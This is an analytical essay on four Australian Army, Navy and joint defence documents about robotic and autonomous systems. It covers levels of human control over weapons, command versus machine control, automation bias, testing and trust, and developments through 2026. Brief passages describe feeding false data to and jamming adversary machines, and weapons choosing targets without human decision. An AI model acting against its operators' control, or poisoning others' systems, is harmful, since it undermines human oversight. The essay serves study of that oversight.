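# Ethics, trust, law and human control in the Australian Army and Navy strategies for robotic and autonomous systems

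## The four documents, who wrote them and what force they have

Robotic and autonomous systems, or RAS, is the Australian Defence Force's term for machines and software that act at a distance from a human operator, perform cognitive tasks for a human, or both. The term covers a bomb-disposal robot under remote control, a drone that chooses its own route, and a program that runs entirely inside a computer network. Between 2018 and 2022, the Army, the Navy and the Defence Force's joint planners published four documents about how Australia should acquire and use such systems. The documents mostly cover equipment, research and workforce, but all four also discuss the command of armed machines and the law that applies to them.

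The Australian Army published first, with its *Robotic & Autonomous Systems Strategy* (2018), which is dated October 2018 on the cover and December 2018 on the title page. The Army's research centre lists it under 11 March 2020, probably the day the web page went up. The strategy's stated purpose is to set a path towards an army that can deploy quickly, concentrate, disperse to survive, and defeat an opponent's advanced technology. The Chief of Army wrote mainly for the Army's own planners, though he also wanted to guide industry and universities. The tone is exploratory, and he expected to revise the text as the Army gained experience.

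The Royal Australian Navy's *RAS-AI Strategy 2040* (2020) followed in October 2020 and added artificial intelligence to the title. It sets out a twenty-year vision for readers in the Navy, the wider Defence organisation, allied forces and industry. *Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Vine, 2020), the only joint document of the four, appeared a month later. Robert Vine, a squadron leader on the joint planning staff, wrote it for people who plan operations, design the future force, run experiments and teach officers. The Australian Army's *Robotic & Autonomous Systems Strategy v2.0* (2022) then revised the Army's first strategy and added more on how the Army would organise the work.

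| Document | Date | Responsible office | Signatory | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2018 Army strategy | October/December 2018 | Future Land Warfare Branch, Army Headquarters | Lieutenant General Rick Burr, Chief of Army | 31 pages |
| The Navy strategy | October 2020 | Warfare Innovation Navy | Vice Admiral Michael Noonan, Chief of Navy | 28 pages |
| The Concept | 16 November 2020 | Force Design Division | Vice Admiral David Johnston, Vice Chief of the Defence Force | 73 pages and a protected annex |
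| The 2022 Army strategy | August 2022 | Robotic and Autonomous Systems Implementation Coordination Office, Army Headquarters | Lieutenant General Simon Stuart, Chief of Army | 44 pages before the endnotes |

### What a strategy and a concept can require

In a service strategy, the chief of one service states what that service will pursue. A joint concept describes a way the whole force might fight, which analysts then test so that planners have what Vine calls "justified confidence" before the government spends money. Johnston adds in the foreword that joint concepts feed into the Integrated Investment Program, Defence's long-term purchasing plan. Under this model, the concept comes before the service strategies, so Vine directs the services to write strategies for their own domains. In practice, two of the three service strategies already existed.

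None of the four documents is a law or an order on the use of force. The Concept does bind the people inside Defence who choose and design equipment. Capability managers, the senior officers responsible for each class of equipment, "must consider" RAS for every capability under development, and the options they put forward have to conform to seven principles. Six of the principles use the word "should", and the other is that RAS "must" work in teams under human command. A further list of eleven design characteristics uses "must" twice, to require that machines allow several levels of human control and that they make assessments that help people comply with international humanitarian law, the law governing how wars are fought, including the protection of civilians.

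An officer deciding whether to fire relies on the law, rules of engagement and doctrine rather than on these documents. Vine treats doctrine and policy as still to be reviewed once the Concept is published, which implies that the Concept does not settle them. The Australian Army likewise leaves the lead on autonomous weapons policy to Defence's Strategic Policy Division, working with the foreign ministry. A commander who departed from one of the documents would not break the law in doing so alone, but would still be bound by the legal duties the documents describe.

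### How the texts connect

The Navy published its strategy a month before the Vice Chief approved the Concept, yet the strategy's glossary describes the same four levels of human control in almost the same words. The levels range from full human control to a machine that a person only starts. The Navy strategy adds only a second name for the last level, "Human Before the Loop".

The Concept's drafting history probably explains the overlap. Vine wrote an outline in October 2019, held three workshops, and circulated a draft for comment by the end of June 2020. He consulted the head of Warfare Innovation Navy and the Navy's director of robotics and autonomous systems. The Royal Australian Navy promised a maritime concept that would nest within a "Defence RAS Concept 2040", so it knew that concept was coming. Some of the overlap may be older, since both texts take their definitions of command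 and control from a 2019 Defence Force concept.

The Army strategy and the Concept openly draw on each other. Vine lists the 2018 Army strategy among his sources and consulted two Army planning offices. Four years later, the Army described its second edition as drawing on the Concept and nested under it, and adopted the Concept's spectrum of autonomy.

The Defence Science and Technology Group, Defence's research agency, helped produce the Concept. It supplied the lead analyst, Elizabeth Kohn, a specialist in wargaming and experimentation, and a red-team report, which looks for a plan's weaknesses as an opponent would. Vine cites that report when he warns that an enemy who captures a machine also captures its algorithms and data, that an enemy could cut off the factories replacing lost machines, and that crews will have to believe their equipment really is expendable. He also relies on it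 for much of what he says about trust.

Johnston wrote that the agency had tested the Concept to confirm that its ideas were fit for purpose. The drafting dates suggest that this testing was limited. Vine issued a "draft for experimentation" on 6 August 2020 and the next draft on 7 October. Two months is enough time to examine an idea but hardly enough to try out a new kind of force, and Vine himself lists many subjects that still needed study.

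### What counts as autonomous

All four documents adopt the American analyst Paul Scharre's definition of autonomy as the ability of a machine to perform a task without human input, but they use the word in more than one sense. Scharre's definition covers a great many machines, including sea mines, which need nobody to set them off once they are laid.

The glossaries of the Royal Australian Navy and Vine also define an "autonomous system", much more narrowly, as one that works out for itself how to perform the tasks that lead to a goal. A sea mine does not qualify because it follows fixed rules, and Vine classes it as "automatic". In 2020 he doubted that any fully autonomous system existed, and suggested that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, was perhaps the closest. The choice of definition therefore affects how much a promise about autonomous systems covers. It covers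 many weapons in Scharre's sense but, by Vine's reckoning, might have covered none in 2020.

In 2018 the Australian Army warned that calling a platform autonomous can mislead when only some of its parts are autonomous. It advised asking instead how much a person contributes, how much discretion the machine has, and which function has been automated. The second edition sets a rule that a platform is fully autonomous only if every sub-system is autonomous and an autonomous supervisor controls them all. A car that parks itself does not qualify, because the driver still decides when to use the parking system.

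The Army's definition of RAS also changed between editions. In 2018 the systems "perform tasks as directed by humans", while in 2022 they achieve "tasks and goals", still at human direction. Adding goals extends the definition to the machines Vine had distinguished as autonomous, which are given an aim and find their own method.

Lethal autonomous weapons have no agreed definition, but the term usually means weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human decision. States have discussed them at the United Nations, in a group of experts set up in 2016 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Australian documents take positions on these weapons without defining exactly which weapons they mean. Both editions of the Army strategy note that the definition is not agreed, and neither Vine's glossary nor the Navy's includes the term, although Vine uses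 it.

### Why a small force wants machines

Australia has a small military and a large maritime area. The Royal Australian Navy puts the country's maritime jurisdiction at more than 10 million square kilometres and its area of direct security interest at more than a tenth of the Earth's surface. All four documents start from some version of this mismatch and give three main reasons for using robotic and autonomous systems.

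Vine proposes using many small, cheap machines, some of them expendable, to achieve mass, meaning an advantageous concentration of combat power in space or time. Australia has instead bought small numbers of expensive platforms that do many jobs, so losing one removes a large share of the force. He argues that commercial development is making such machines smaller and cheaper, and that a machine with a single job can stay small and cheap. Defence will then need more of them to cover the same work, and a manufacturing base able to replace the losses. Vine labels the early steps of this argument as assumptions, and concedes that Australia's manufacturing is modest compared with that of other countries in its region.

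Vine expects that some attacks will leave people no time to understand what is happening and weigh the options, and that some Australian systems will therefore have to decide at machine speed. The Navy expects the same in engagements at sea. The Army also sees better software as a way to make headquarters smaller, and so easier to move and harder to find.

The remaining reason is that machines can reduce the risk to people by clearing explosives, breaching obstacles and entering contaminated ground. Vine adds that replacing a dead crew's training and experience can take years, while a new machine can load the latest data as soon as it leaves the factory. He also hopes for fewer civilian deaths, because machines do not tire or seek revenge.

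Weapons are within scope. Vine writes that as adversaries adopt these technologies, Australia will need RAS in a broad range of roles, including "the employment of lethal effects".

The case has weak points, some of which the authors admit. The Australian Army accepted in 2018 that more machines would at first increase demand for maintenance, bandwidth and command arrangements. Cheap mass is also available to everybody, and Vine expects groups of limited means to mount saturation attacks with it, so he devotes a good part of the Concept to defeating other people's machines. If both sides can buy mass cheaply, Australia gains only by using it better, and the argument from cost does not show that Australia will.

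### What followed

The 2018 Army strategy had suggested that the Army's scattered work on innovation might need coordinating. The result was the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Implementation Coordination Office (RICO), which the Army created in March 2020. According to Shephard's *Australian Army creates new office to manage disruptive technology*, the office began with A$5 million a year, and a Defence spokesperson said it would emphasise the ethical implementation of the Army's strategy. The government's 2020 Force Structure Plan allocated far more, A$7–11 billion over a decade, to uncrewed platforms for the Army.

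RICO works mainly through a project called LAND 135, which buys representative systems to learn what soldiers need and how the machines behave, then passes that knowledge to the programs that buy equipment for service. The Australian Army stresses that LAND 135 itself does not buy equipment for immediate use. One trial used 20 M113 armoured vehicles that BAE Systems had converted to run with or without a crew. When Shephard's *Australian Army experiments with UGVs, but seeks understanding before proliferation* appeared, the Army had not yet bought uncrewed ground vehicles at scale.

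In the middle of 2026, the Australian Army's *Army Innovation Day 2026* was still inviting industry to propose autonomous systems that let small units generate mass along contested coasts. This repeats Vine's argument almost unchanged. RICO's standing is less clear. In the Australian Army's *AID26 Market Briefing Transcript* (2026), Colonel Jake Penley, Director of Army Advanced Capabilities, says his directorate "has typically been within" RICO, which may or may not indicate a reorganisation.

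The Royal Australian Navy turned its strategy into a four-year programme of work in the *RAS-AI Campaign Plan 2025*, written some time after September 2021. The plan sets up a repeating cycle in which the Navy identifies a gap, defines it, assigns it funding and a priority, and then runs experiments meant to lead to a purchase. A mine-countermeasures project, SEA 1905, was to go first. The plan also ranks the Navy strategy below the Concept in the hierarchy of guidance, although the strategy appeared first. *Australia progresses autonomous patrol boat project* (Rahmat, 2024) traces the background of later trials of a large uncrewed patrol boat to the 2020 strategy.

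The Navy had promised to review that strategy in 2024. No published review has been found, and in August 2026 the Navy still offered the 2020 text and the Campaign Plan on its website. It may have reviewed the strategy and kept the results internal, as it did with other parts of its planning.

The Defence Ministers' release *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (19 October 2026) reports that Ghost Shark, an extra-large uncrewed submarine built by Anduril in New South Wales, is coming off the production line "at an increasing rate" and being delivered to the Navy. The 2026 National Defence Strategy and its investment program provide up to A$5.8 billion over the decade for autonomous and uncrewed undersea warfare, including A$1.7 billion for the Ghost Shark fleet. The ministers also unveiled payloads for Ghost Shark and two other uncrewed craft, which the Navy developed with industry,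 the Defence Science and Technology Group and Defence's innovation accelerator. Newdick (2026) reports in *Ghost Shark Extra-Large Uncrewed Underwater Vehicles' Payload Bay Seen For First Time* that Ghost Shark's roles include launching aerial drones, laying mines and delivering supplies to the seabed.

Ghost Shark only partly fits the 2020 documents. It is a common platform with interchangeable payloads, as Vine had called for, but he had also assumed that the machines would be small, cheap and single-purpose, which Ghost Shark is not. The Navy's 2020 forecast listed minelaying as a possible mission for uncrewed surface vessels but not for underwater ones. The ministers did not explain what level of human control will apply when Ghost Shark lays a mine.

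Some observers think the whole effort is too slow. *Aligning for advantage*, a December 2025 report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, says policy is heading the right way but risks being too cautious, and urges Defence to update its policy and put it into practice. Vine had already warned, in the documents themselves, that the technology would move faster than Defence's purchasing process. Evidence from 2026 suggests this criticism fits the Army better than the Navy's undersea program.

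Of the four documents, only the 2018 Army strategy has clearly been replaced, by the Army's second edition. The Navy strategy is still available, although its promised review date has passed, and there is no public sign of a second version of the Concept. The three later texts all take their strategic setting from the 2020 Defence Strategic Update, but Australian governments have since produced a strategic review in 2023 and National Defence Strategies in 2024 and 2026. In March 2026 Defence also issued its first department-wide policy settings for the responsible use of AI, which have an authority over daily practice that a strategy or a concept lacks.

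## Human control: what people decide and what machines may do

Vine's requirement for teams under human command does not guarantee that a person will decide on every attack, because "command" has a narrower meaning here. That meaning comes from the Australian Department of Defence's *ADF Concept for Command and Control of the Future Force* (2019), which Vine had written with two colleagues.

### Command and control as separate jobs

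Australian doctrine had treated control as part of a commander's authority. Vine and his colleagues proposed separating control from command. Command means deciding what forces are to achieve, and only a person with lawful authority can exercise it. Control means working out how to achieve it by coordinating the units involved, which a person or a machine can do.

The Army and Navy strategies keep machines out of command because a human chain of command makes somebody accountable for the use of force, and because software cannot supply the creative thinking of a commander and staff. Under the strategies, artificial intelligence would still take on control, with as much autonomy as the situation and the risk of a bad outcome allowed.

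The main purpose of the split was to help the force survive attacks on its headquarters. If a few centres make all the decisions, an enemy can cut them off or overwhelm them with information. The force can keep fighting if a ship or staff officer can coordinate other units without commanding them. In one illustration, a patrol in a city hands control of several supporting units to what appears to be an uncrewed aircraft, but keeps control of the frigate providing gunfire. The paper does not explain whether the aircraft's software or its operators would do the coordinating.

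Separating the functions also lets the Australian Department of Defence set different policies for AI in each. It gives the example of the electromagnetic spectrum, where people may be unable to keep up with an enemy operating at machine speed. A commander would tell a machine what to achieve, set its priorities and list what it may and may not do. The machine would then run the activity.

Human command therefore means that a person sets the aim and answers for it, not that a person approves each shot. The boundary between command and control also depends on how specific the order is. If an admiral orders a system to protect a group of ships, choosing which aircraft to shoot down is a question of "how", and so a matter of control. If the admiral orders it to shoot down a particular aircraft, that choice is a matter of command. The 2019 definitions do not settle how specific an order has to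 be.

### Four levels of control and four kinds of machine

The four levels of human control first appeared in the 2019 concept, as ways of teaming people with machines. Vine repeats them almost unchanged.

| Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Full human control | Nothing on its own | Controls every function, directly or remotely |
| Human in the loop | Some functions | Performs steps that the machine needs to finish the task |
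| Human on the loop | Every function | Can stop or change the outcome before the task ends |
| Human starts the loop | Every function, through to the end | Sets the limits and starts the machine |

If the person does nothing, a task with a human in the loop stops, while a task with a human on the loop goes ahead.

Vine describes the last level in two slightly different ways. In his introduction, a person sets the start and end of the task, and the machine works within an ethical framework that meets Australia's legal obligations. In his formal definition, the person sets "operational parameters" and starts the machine, but Vine mentions neither an end point nor an ethical framework.

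The levels form one axis of a chart, and the way the machine reasons forms the other. Remote systems are at the bottom and can do little without an operator. Automatic systems come next and follow rules. Autonomic systems are above them and carry out a task that a person has defined, but weigh probabilities as they do so. Autonomous systems are at the top. They choose their own route to a goal and can change it along the way.

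Vine places some familiar machines on the chart, but warns that the placements are only his opinion. A bomb-disposal robot is a remote system under full human control. Some air-defence systems have a self-defence mode that fires at anything meeting preset criteria unless an operator overrides it, so they are automatic with a human on the loop. The mine is also automatic. Vine does not discuss who controls it, but by his definitions it belongs under "human starts the loop". AlphaZero, his nearest candidate for an autonomous system, reached a high standard within four hours, but only on a board where every piece is visible and the rules never change.

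The chart needs separate axes for reasoning ability and human supervision because one doesn't determine the other. A mine has less reasoning ability and less supervision than almost any other weapon, while a much more intelligent machine might need a person's approval at every step.

The three classes are open to question. P. Milani, writing in 2020 for The Cove, the Army's professional development website, found the similar classes in the 2018 Army strategy hard to apply. His example was the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that follows simple rules but copes well with changes in a room and needs little help. He proposed categories modelled on the levels of driving automation used for cars, which specify the tasks that pass from person to machine. Vine lists Milani's paper among his sources but keeps the three classes. Vine's second axis partly answers the criticism because it records what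 the person does.

### One aircraft at several levels

To show how the chart applies to a whole platform, Vine describes an imaginary armed aircraft. Its functions sit at different levels of control.

| Function | What the aircraft does | What the person does | If communications fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off and landing | Flies itself | Supervises | Vine does not specify |
| Flying the mission | Decides where to place itself to meet its goals | Sets the goals | Vine does not specify |
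| Identifying targets | Compares what it detects with a stored database, and learns from new data | Corrects wrong identifications | The aircraft limits its learning |
| Attacking | Passes targeting data to its weapons and prepares them | Confirms the attack | The aircraft does not fire |

The aircraft limits its learning because nobody is there to correct it. Without that limit, it could add a wrong identification to its database and repeat the mistake. The rule for weapons is stricter, since the aircraft treats the lack of a reply as a refusal.

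Even so, the aircraft finds the target, classifies it and prepares the weapon before the person takes part. Vine also leaves it unclear whether the aircraft or the operator checks that the attack complies with the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may fire. If the aircraft does, the operator approves an attack that it has already assessed as permissible.

The safeguard would let an enemy disarm the aircraft by jamming its link. Vine takes jamming seriously and recommends that Australia use it against other countries' machines. Elsewhere in the Concept, he proposes swarms that do not need constant contact with a central controller, and expects that an operator will eventually guide a swarm that "controls its own actions". He does not say whether a swarm that loses contact should also hold its fire. He gives the aircraft's settings as an example of what a commander could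 choose and does not make them a rule for other weapons.

In the 2018 edition of its strategy, the Australian Army wanted machines that could "continue to operate or shut down" when there was no network and a person had no backup controls. In the 2022 edition, it wanted them to be able to "selectively operate" in the same conditions. Selective operation may include shutting down, but the 2022 edition no longer mentions shutting down.

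### How the Army and the Navy differ

The Australian Army wrote in 2018 that the ethical issues around autonomous weapons mainly concerned where the human sits in the decision cycle. It listed "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human off the loop" without choosing among them. It expected AI to feature in many decisions in the longer term, with the human still "at the heart of decision-making", but it did not make that human role a requirement.

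The main text of the second edition omits both passages. The Australian Army kept a line about moving away from "human-centric methods of operation", but this line concerns how the Army explores new equipment and designs its units, not a decision to take people out of the use of force. The second edition is also subordinate to the Concept, which requires human command, but the 2022 text itself contains no equivalent of the 2018 expectation.

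The second edition also has a table that sets out the range of autonomy. The Army presents it as a summary of Vine's model, but the table gives each kind of machine a single human role.

| Kind of system | Human role in the 2022 Army strategy |
|---|---|
| Remotely operated | Full human control |
| Automatic | Monitor and intervene (human in the loop) |
| Autonomic | Supervise the task (human on the loop) |
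| Autonomous | Collaborate and rely (human starts the loop) |

This merges the two axes, and Vine's own examples no longer fit. A mine is automatic, so the table classes it as having a human in the loop, but nobody takes part when a ship sets it off. The air-defence system is also automatic, but in self-defence mode it fires unless somebody stops it, which puts the human on the loop. The Army's description of the role, "monitor-intervene", also matches Vine's definition of "on the loop" better than "in the loop".

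The table could mislead someone choosing equipment. It suggests that simple weapons always have a person involved, and that buying a more capable machine means accepting less supervision. Vine's aircraft shows that neither has to be true. The Army was probably only simplifying, since it introduces the table by explaining that autonomy depends on both human input and technical ability.

The Royal Australian Navy follows the 2019 division more closely and describes its approach as human command and machine control. Its glossary omits the autonomic class and adds that fixed rules can regulate an autonomous system. The Navy also insists that human command remain responsible for the decisions its machines make.

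The Navy plans to build a common control system for directing many kinds of uncrewed vehicle at sea, on land, in the air and in space. Commanders could use it to regroup vehicles quickly, including those of allied forces, and the Navy hopes eventually to use it to bring new vehicles into service within days. Small AI programs, each with a narrow job, would manage the network, plan missions and keep the vehicles out of each other's way. Operators would drive individual vehicles at first, and later direct and monitor teams of them.

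This last change may weaken supervision. Milani reported in The Cove that a person supervising five robots can do little else. He added that a human on the loop needs enough data from each robot to judge whether to step in, and that this data is hard to send where bandwidth is limited or hills block the signal. He was writing about ground robots, and ships may be easier to oversee because they are usually fewer and slower. But an operator who nominally supervises twenty vehicles may be watching only a few. The Defence Science and Technology Group has published a case study of a hypothetical system in which one operator manages several uncrewed vehicles with AI's help. It recommends that Defence develop a framework of accountability for decisions made by and with AI, and educate and train the people involved.

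### Whether a weapon may choose its own target

None of the four documents forbids a weapon from choosing and attacking a target after launch. The fourth level of control allows it, since a machine at that level can operate without a person once started. Vine and the Royal Australian Navy both define this level without excluding weapons. The Navy also forecasts that uncrewed surface vessels will counter fast attack craft under remote operation in the near term and autonomously in the far term, but does not specify what a person would do in the autonomous version.

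Vine comes closest to a restriction in requiring that machines allow several levels of human control. This requirement concerns what the equipment can do and does not specify which level a commander must use. It could still affect purchases, because a weapon with only one mode would fail it. But it is weaker than it looks, because Vine introduces it as one of the design characteristics that equipment "should" have.

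The firm limits come from law. The Navy will not deploy a weapon it cannot use lawfully, and the Army promises its weapons will comply with international law. Whether these promises rule out a particular autonomous weapon depends on what the law requires.

Vine lets the commander decide the level of control, within the law, by weighing what the machine can do against the risk of using it in that situation. Defence must give the commander enough information and technical advice to understand how the machine carries out its mission and where it might fail. In March 2026 Defence adopted a similar approach for AI generally, which its *Artificial intelligence* web page summarises as managing risk through proportionate controls.

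There is a good case for this discretion, because a ship facing incoming missiles in open ocean needs different settings from one in a strait full of fishing boats, and a single rule could be too loose for one and too strict for the other. But Vine also lets commanders consider "operational necessity" and sets no minimum level of control for attacks on people. Rules of engagement could set one, but nothing in the Concept itself stops a commander under enough pressure from choosing the lowest level.

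### Decisions at machine speed

That pressure will grow if, as Vine expects, some Australian systems have to decide at machine speed. Two of the four levels would then be hard to maintain. A human in the loop would be too slow, and a human on the loop could intervene only if they understood what the machine was doing before it finished. An operator who needs twenty seconds to understand a ten-second engagement has no more influence over it than someone who started the machine and walked away.

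The commander can still control the machine in advance by limiting where it operates, for how long and against what, and by deciding whether to switch it on at all. A system that fires only at incoming missiles, for a few minutes, around a single ship, leaves much less to chance than one that searches for vehicles to attack across a province. The documents do not require such strict limits, although the 2019 idea of allowed and disallowed actions is a step towards them.

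Vine writes that commanders will sometimes need a machine's speed and sometimes a person's judgement, for instance about cultural effects. In his example of a planning system, the commander supplies the goals, and the machine proposes ways to reach them and assesses the risks. Planning staff review the proposals, change them if necessary and authorise the system to issue the orders.

### Deference to the machine

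Critics doubt that a person in this position decides very much. *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026), published on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, argues that operators under pressure tend to defer to a machine's output (automation bias), and that their job gradually changes from assessing the evidence to confirming a recommendation. The objection applies to Vine's aircraft, since an operator who always presses "confirm" satisfies the definition of a human in the loop. A 2026 article in The Cove describes an Australian commander who must answer for an AI system's target recommendations without being able to audit them fully, "on a clock that closes in ninety seconds".

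The Strategist cites no study of how often operators defer to machines. It also misdescribes Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review new weapons, as a rule about human judgement in targeting. Its proposed remedies are more useful. Defence would build in pauses for human review before anyone acts on a system's recommendation, keep records that allow important decisions to be audited, and declare certain decisions off limits to automation. The pauses would not help a ship with seconds to stop a missile, but they would suit a government deciding whether to put forces on alert during a crisis.

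Vine warns that some personnel may be overconfident in machines whose weaknesses they have never experienced. He wants machines to explain their recommendations, and suggests using several systems with different data and algorithms so that decision-makers see a wider range of options. The Royal Australian Navy wants to train operators to "trust but verify", and warns against letting them become dependent or complacent.

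Operators need time to read a machine's explanation or compare two systems that disagree. When they have only ninety seconds, most of the verifying has to happen beforehand, through training and tests of how the machine behaves. Both Army strategies also encourage haste by quoting Major General Mick Ryan's remark that the human is becoming the slowest element in decision-making. None of the four documents sets a minimum time for reviewing a target or a maximum number of machines for one operator, so a commander asked for a faster answer has no set limit to cite.

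## Trust: how a commander could know that a system will behave

Commanders who have no time to check a machine's decisions must rely on what they already know about it. All four documents discuss this as a problem of trust. Vine gives the fullest account because he separates what people believe about a machine from what Defence has shown it can do.

### Trust, trustworthiness and confidence

Vine defines trust as a firm belief in the reliability, truth or ability of someone or something. If crews distrust a good machine, they will leave it unused, and Defence will lose the advantage it paid for. They will also use a poor machine in situations it can't handle if they trust it.

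Trustworthiness is a property of the machine. Defence demonstrates it by showing that the machine gives consistently valid results across a range of scenarios. Defence's existing tests give a yes or no result, but Vine treats trustworthiness as a matter of degree that depends on the situation. A system that identifies ships well in open water may do badly in a crowded harbour, so a commander could reasonably rely on it only in open water.

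People gain confidence in their equipment through experience in training, exercises and operations, where they learn what it does well and badly and adjust their tactics to suit. Since experience varies, some people will have too little confidence in a machine and others too much.

Vine wants Defence to test its machines and give people experience with them, so that people's trust is "well-founded". Late in the Concept, however, he blurs the two when he calls for research into how Defence can determine whether systems are trustworthy "by building confidence in their abilities". Confidence is not evidence of trustworthiness, because a crew may become confident after twenty exercises in calm weather with working communications and still know little about how the machine will behave in a storm when an enemy is jamming its communications.

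### Why ordinary testing falls short

To verify a system, testers give it inputs and check that it responds as designed. This suits automatic systems, which follow fixed rules. If an air-defence system fires at anything above a certain speed on a certain heading, testers can try targets just inside and just outside each limit. The results will still apply later because the rules don't change.

Autonomic systems, which weigh probabilities to carry out a set task, are harder to test because the same algorithm may give a different answer when the data in its database changes. Autonomous systems also choose how to reach a goal, and some can alter their algorithms as they learn.

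| Kind of system | What testers can confirm | What may change later |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The rules and the responses they produce | Little, unless a person changes the rules |
| Autonomic | The algorithm | The results, as the data changes |
| Autonomous | The goal | The method, and sometimes the algorithm |

Autonomous systems are also hard to test because they can face so many different situations. The Royal Australian Navy quotes a 2016 American defence study, which found that conventional testing could not check a machine's response to every possible input. Testing only a sample of situations can also take many trials. If a machine passes 300 independent trials without a failure, testers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 times, they would need about 30,000 trials without a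 failure. These results hold only if the trials resemble real use and the machine has not changed since.

Bad data can also make a sound algorithm produce bad results. Vine gives the example of a sentencing program that recommended harsher sentences for some ethnic groups because the past sentences it used had been harsher for them. Vine also proposes deliberately feeding bad data to other countries' machines by changing the signatures of Australian equipment, planting false information about tactics and altering stored records. In war, an enemy could do the same to Australia, and a machine that learns during operations would learn partly from what the enemy chose to show it.

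### Checking a machine throughout its life

Vine proposes verifying data and algorithms before, during and after operations. Defence would need to know their "pedigree", meaning where they came from and whether they suit the machine's job and surroundings. It would then check how the machine's behaviour changes as it learns. Defence has to plan for data early in a purchase, because a machine delivered without suitable data will not be ready for use.

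Vine also wants people and machines to train together in realistic scenarios. The machines would collect data to learn from, and the people would gain experience with the machines. But training that improves a machine also changes it, so crews may end up with experience of a version that no longer exists.

The Navy hopes to manage such changes by testing continuously. Automated tests would check each small change to the software, and a "test harness" would check its effect on the whole system. The Navy also considers testing during combat, when operators might reprogram a system's algorithms if an enemy found a way to undermine it. A rapid check would then have to re-establish trust in the system. That would be difficult because the crew would have very little time for testing and a mistake could do serious harm.

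Defence could instead stop a machine from learning during a mission, then update and retest it afterwards. The machine would be more predictable but slower to adapt to new enemy tactics. Vine recognises the conflict between continual improvement and the certainty commanders need, and leaves it for further study. In the meantime, he suggests building people's confidence with relatively simple systems.

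### Limiting what a machine can do

The Navy wants its systems to be robust, reliable and repeatable. Robust systems can survive and work in Australian waters. Reliable ones perform their tasks in a way that can be explained and is "within acceptable boundaries", and repeatable ones give high assurance that their behaviour will stay bounded. The Navy therefore aims to keep a machine's actions within known limits, which is easier than predicting each action.

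One attraction of the Navy's small, single-purpose programs, which it calls minimum AI, or "Min-AI", is that they are easier to test thoroughly. A program that only keeps vehicles out of each other's way has fewer situations to handle than one that runs a whole mission, so testers can test a larger share of them. But the Navy plans to use many such programs together, and programs that work well separately may still interfere with each other, so testing the whole system matters as much as testing each part.

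The Navy also hopes to use AI to produce mathematical proofs that a system's behaviour will stay within set limits. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs somebody tried, a proof can cover every input that fits its assumptions. Engineers might prove, for example, that a vessel's software will never steer it across a certain line, provided its position data is accurate. False satellite-navigation signals, which Vine suggests using against enemy machines, would violate that assumption, so the guarantee would no longer hold. Proofs are also better suited to limits on movement than to recognising targets, because nobody can write an exact mathematical description of everything that looks like an enemy ship.

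The Navy also wants to identify the range of scenarios in which it can give assurance about an algorithm. This related aim may be more useful to commanders. It fits Vine's idea of trustworthiness, because a commander would know where to rely on the machine and where not to.

The Navy says learning systems are hard to trust because of unsupervised learning, but the example it gives is of supervised learning, because the program starts with aircraft that an analyst has labelled "friendly" or "enemy" and then finds its own ways to tell them apart. In unsupervised learning, the program has no labels and looks for patterns by itself.

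The difference affects testing, because testers need labelled examples, held back from training, to count a program's mistakes. The Navy's underlying worry is still reasonable, because a supervised program can also learn the wrong pattern. It might recognise enemy aircraft by the background of the photographs, score well in tests, and fail when the background changes.

### What operators can check

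Vine wants machines to explain their decisions, which they could do at the time or afterwards. He thinks these explanations will matter most when a machine finds a solution that no person had considered. Defence would also record the decisions of both people and machines so that it could correct either. But a program may produce a plausible reason that does not match the calculation behind its decision, so Defence would have to test the explanations too.

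The Navy advises operators to "trust but verify". *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), an article about the language of trust in British, American and Australian military documents, traces the phrase to Ronald Reagan's approach to nuclear arms control. The United States could use its own technology to check whether the Soviet Union was keeping its promises, so it did not have to rely on Soviet assurances. Operators similarly need a source of information that does not depend on the machine they are checking, such as a separate sensor. If they have only the machine's own display, they can do little more than trust it.

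### Australian AI and the "black box"

In both editions of its strategy, the Australian Army seeks the trust of users, the wider Defence organisation and the government. Users must be able to trust that a machine will work as intended, avoid unexpected behaviour and cope with poor communications. The Army also expects trust to affect how quickly it can move from improving its existing vehicles to replacing some of them with autonomous ones. But it has not published a way to measure that trust. In 2018 it left the criteria for testing autonomous systems to a later implementation plan, and in 2022 it said it would explore them during development.

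The Army does suggest one way to gain assurance. The 2018 edition argued that the Army might need "Australian derived AI" whose design it could understand, instead of a "black box", because the government remains responsible for how the Army's machines behave. The 2022 edition changed this to "Australian-derived verifiable-by-design AI". Both editions quote a British warning about the growing risk of buying components from foreign suppliers.

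Buying Australian can make a system easier to verify in some ways. Defence may get the source code, the training data and the engineers' help more easily, and may have less reason to fear that a foreign government has tampered with the product. A local supplier could also keep updating the software if a war cut off overseas support.

However, a large neural network is just as hard to interpret if an Australian company trained it. AI from a foreign supplier that shares its code and data and allows independent testing may be easier to check than AI from an Australian supplier that keeps them secret. The 2022 wording is better because it is about whether people can verify the AI, but the Army does not define "verifiable-by-design" and says only that such AI "may" be required.

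Australia will use machines that it did not design, since the Navy wants its common control system to direct allied vehicles too. In *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a special issue of the Australian Army Journal, Assaad, Dorsey and Renic point out that developing AI with allies, including under AUKUS, Australia's security partnership with Britain and the United States, raises problems of differing assurance standards and divided responsibility. Common test standards and shared test results would help more with these machines than a preference for Australian products would.

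### Exercises and testing in 2025 and 2026

Australian forces have recently gained more experience with autonomous machines. *More than just uncrewed* (McHerron, 2026) reports that autonomous M113 armoured vehicles took part in Exercise Talisman Sabre in 2025 and will probably return in 2027. In October 2026, the AUKUS partners tried autonomous and crewed maritime systems together off Southern California (Singsit, *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California*, 2026). Australian, Japanese and American personnel then showed at an exercise in Japan that their autonomous maritime systems could work together (Australian Defence Magazine, *Trilateral experiment tests autonomous maritime systems*, 2026).

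Such events build confidence in Vine's sense, but they are weaker evidence of trustworthiness. Machines from different countries can exchange data perfectly and still pass on a wrong identification. The Royal Australian Navy recognised the difference in 2020, when it wrote that its Autonomous Warrior series of demonstrations was neither a trial nor a test and evaluation activity. But one sentence earlier, it had written that the series was meant to "demonstrate, evaluate and trial" new systems.

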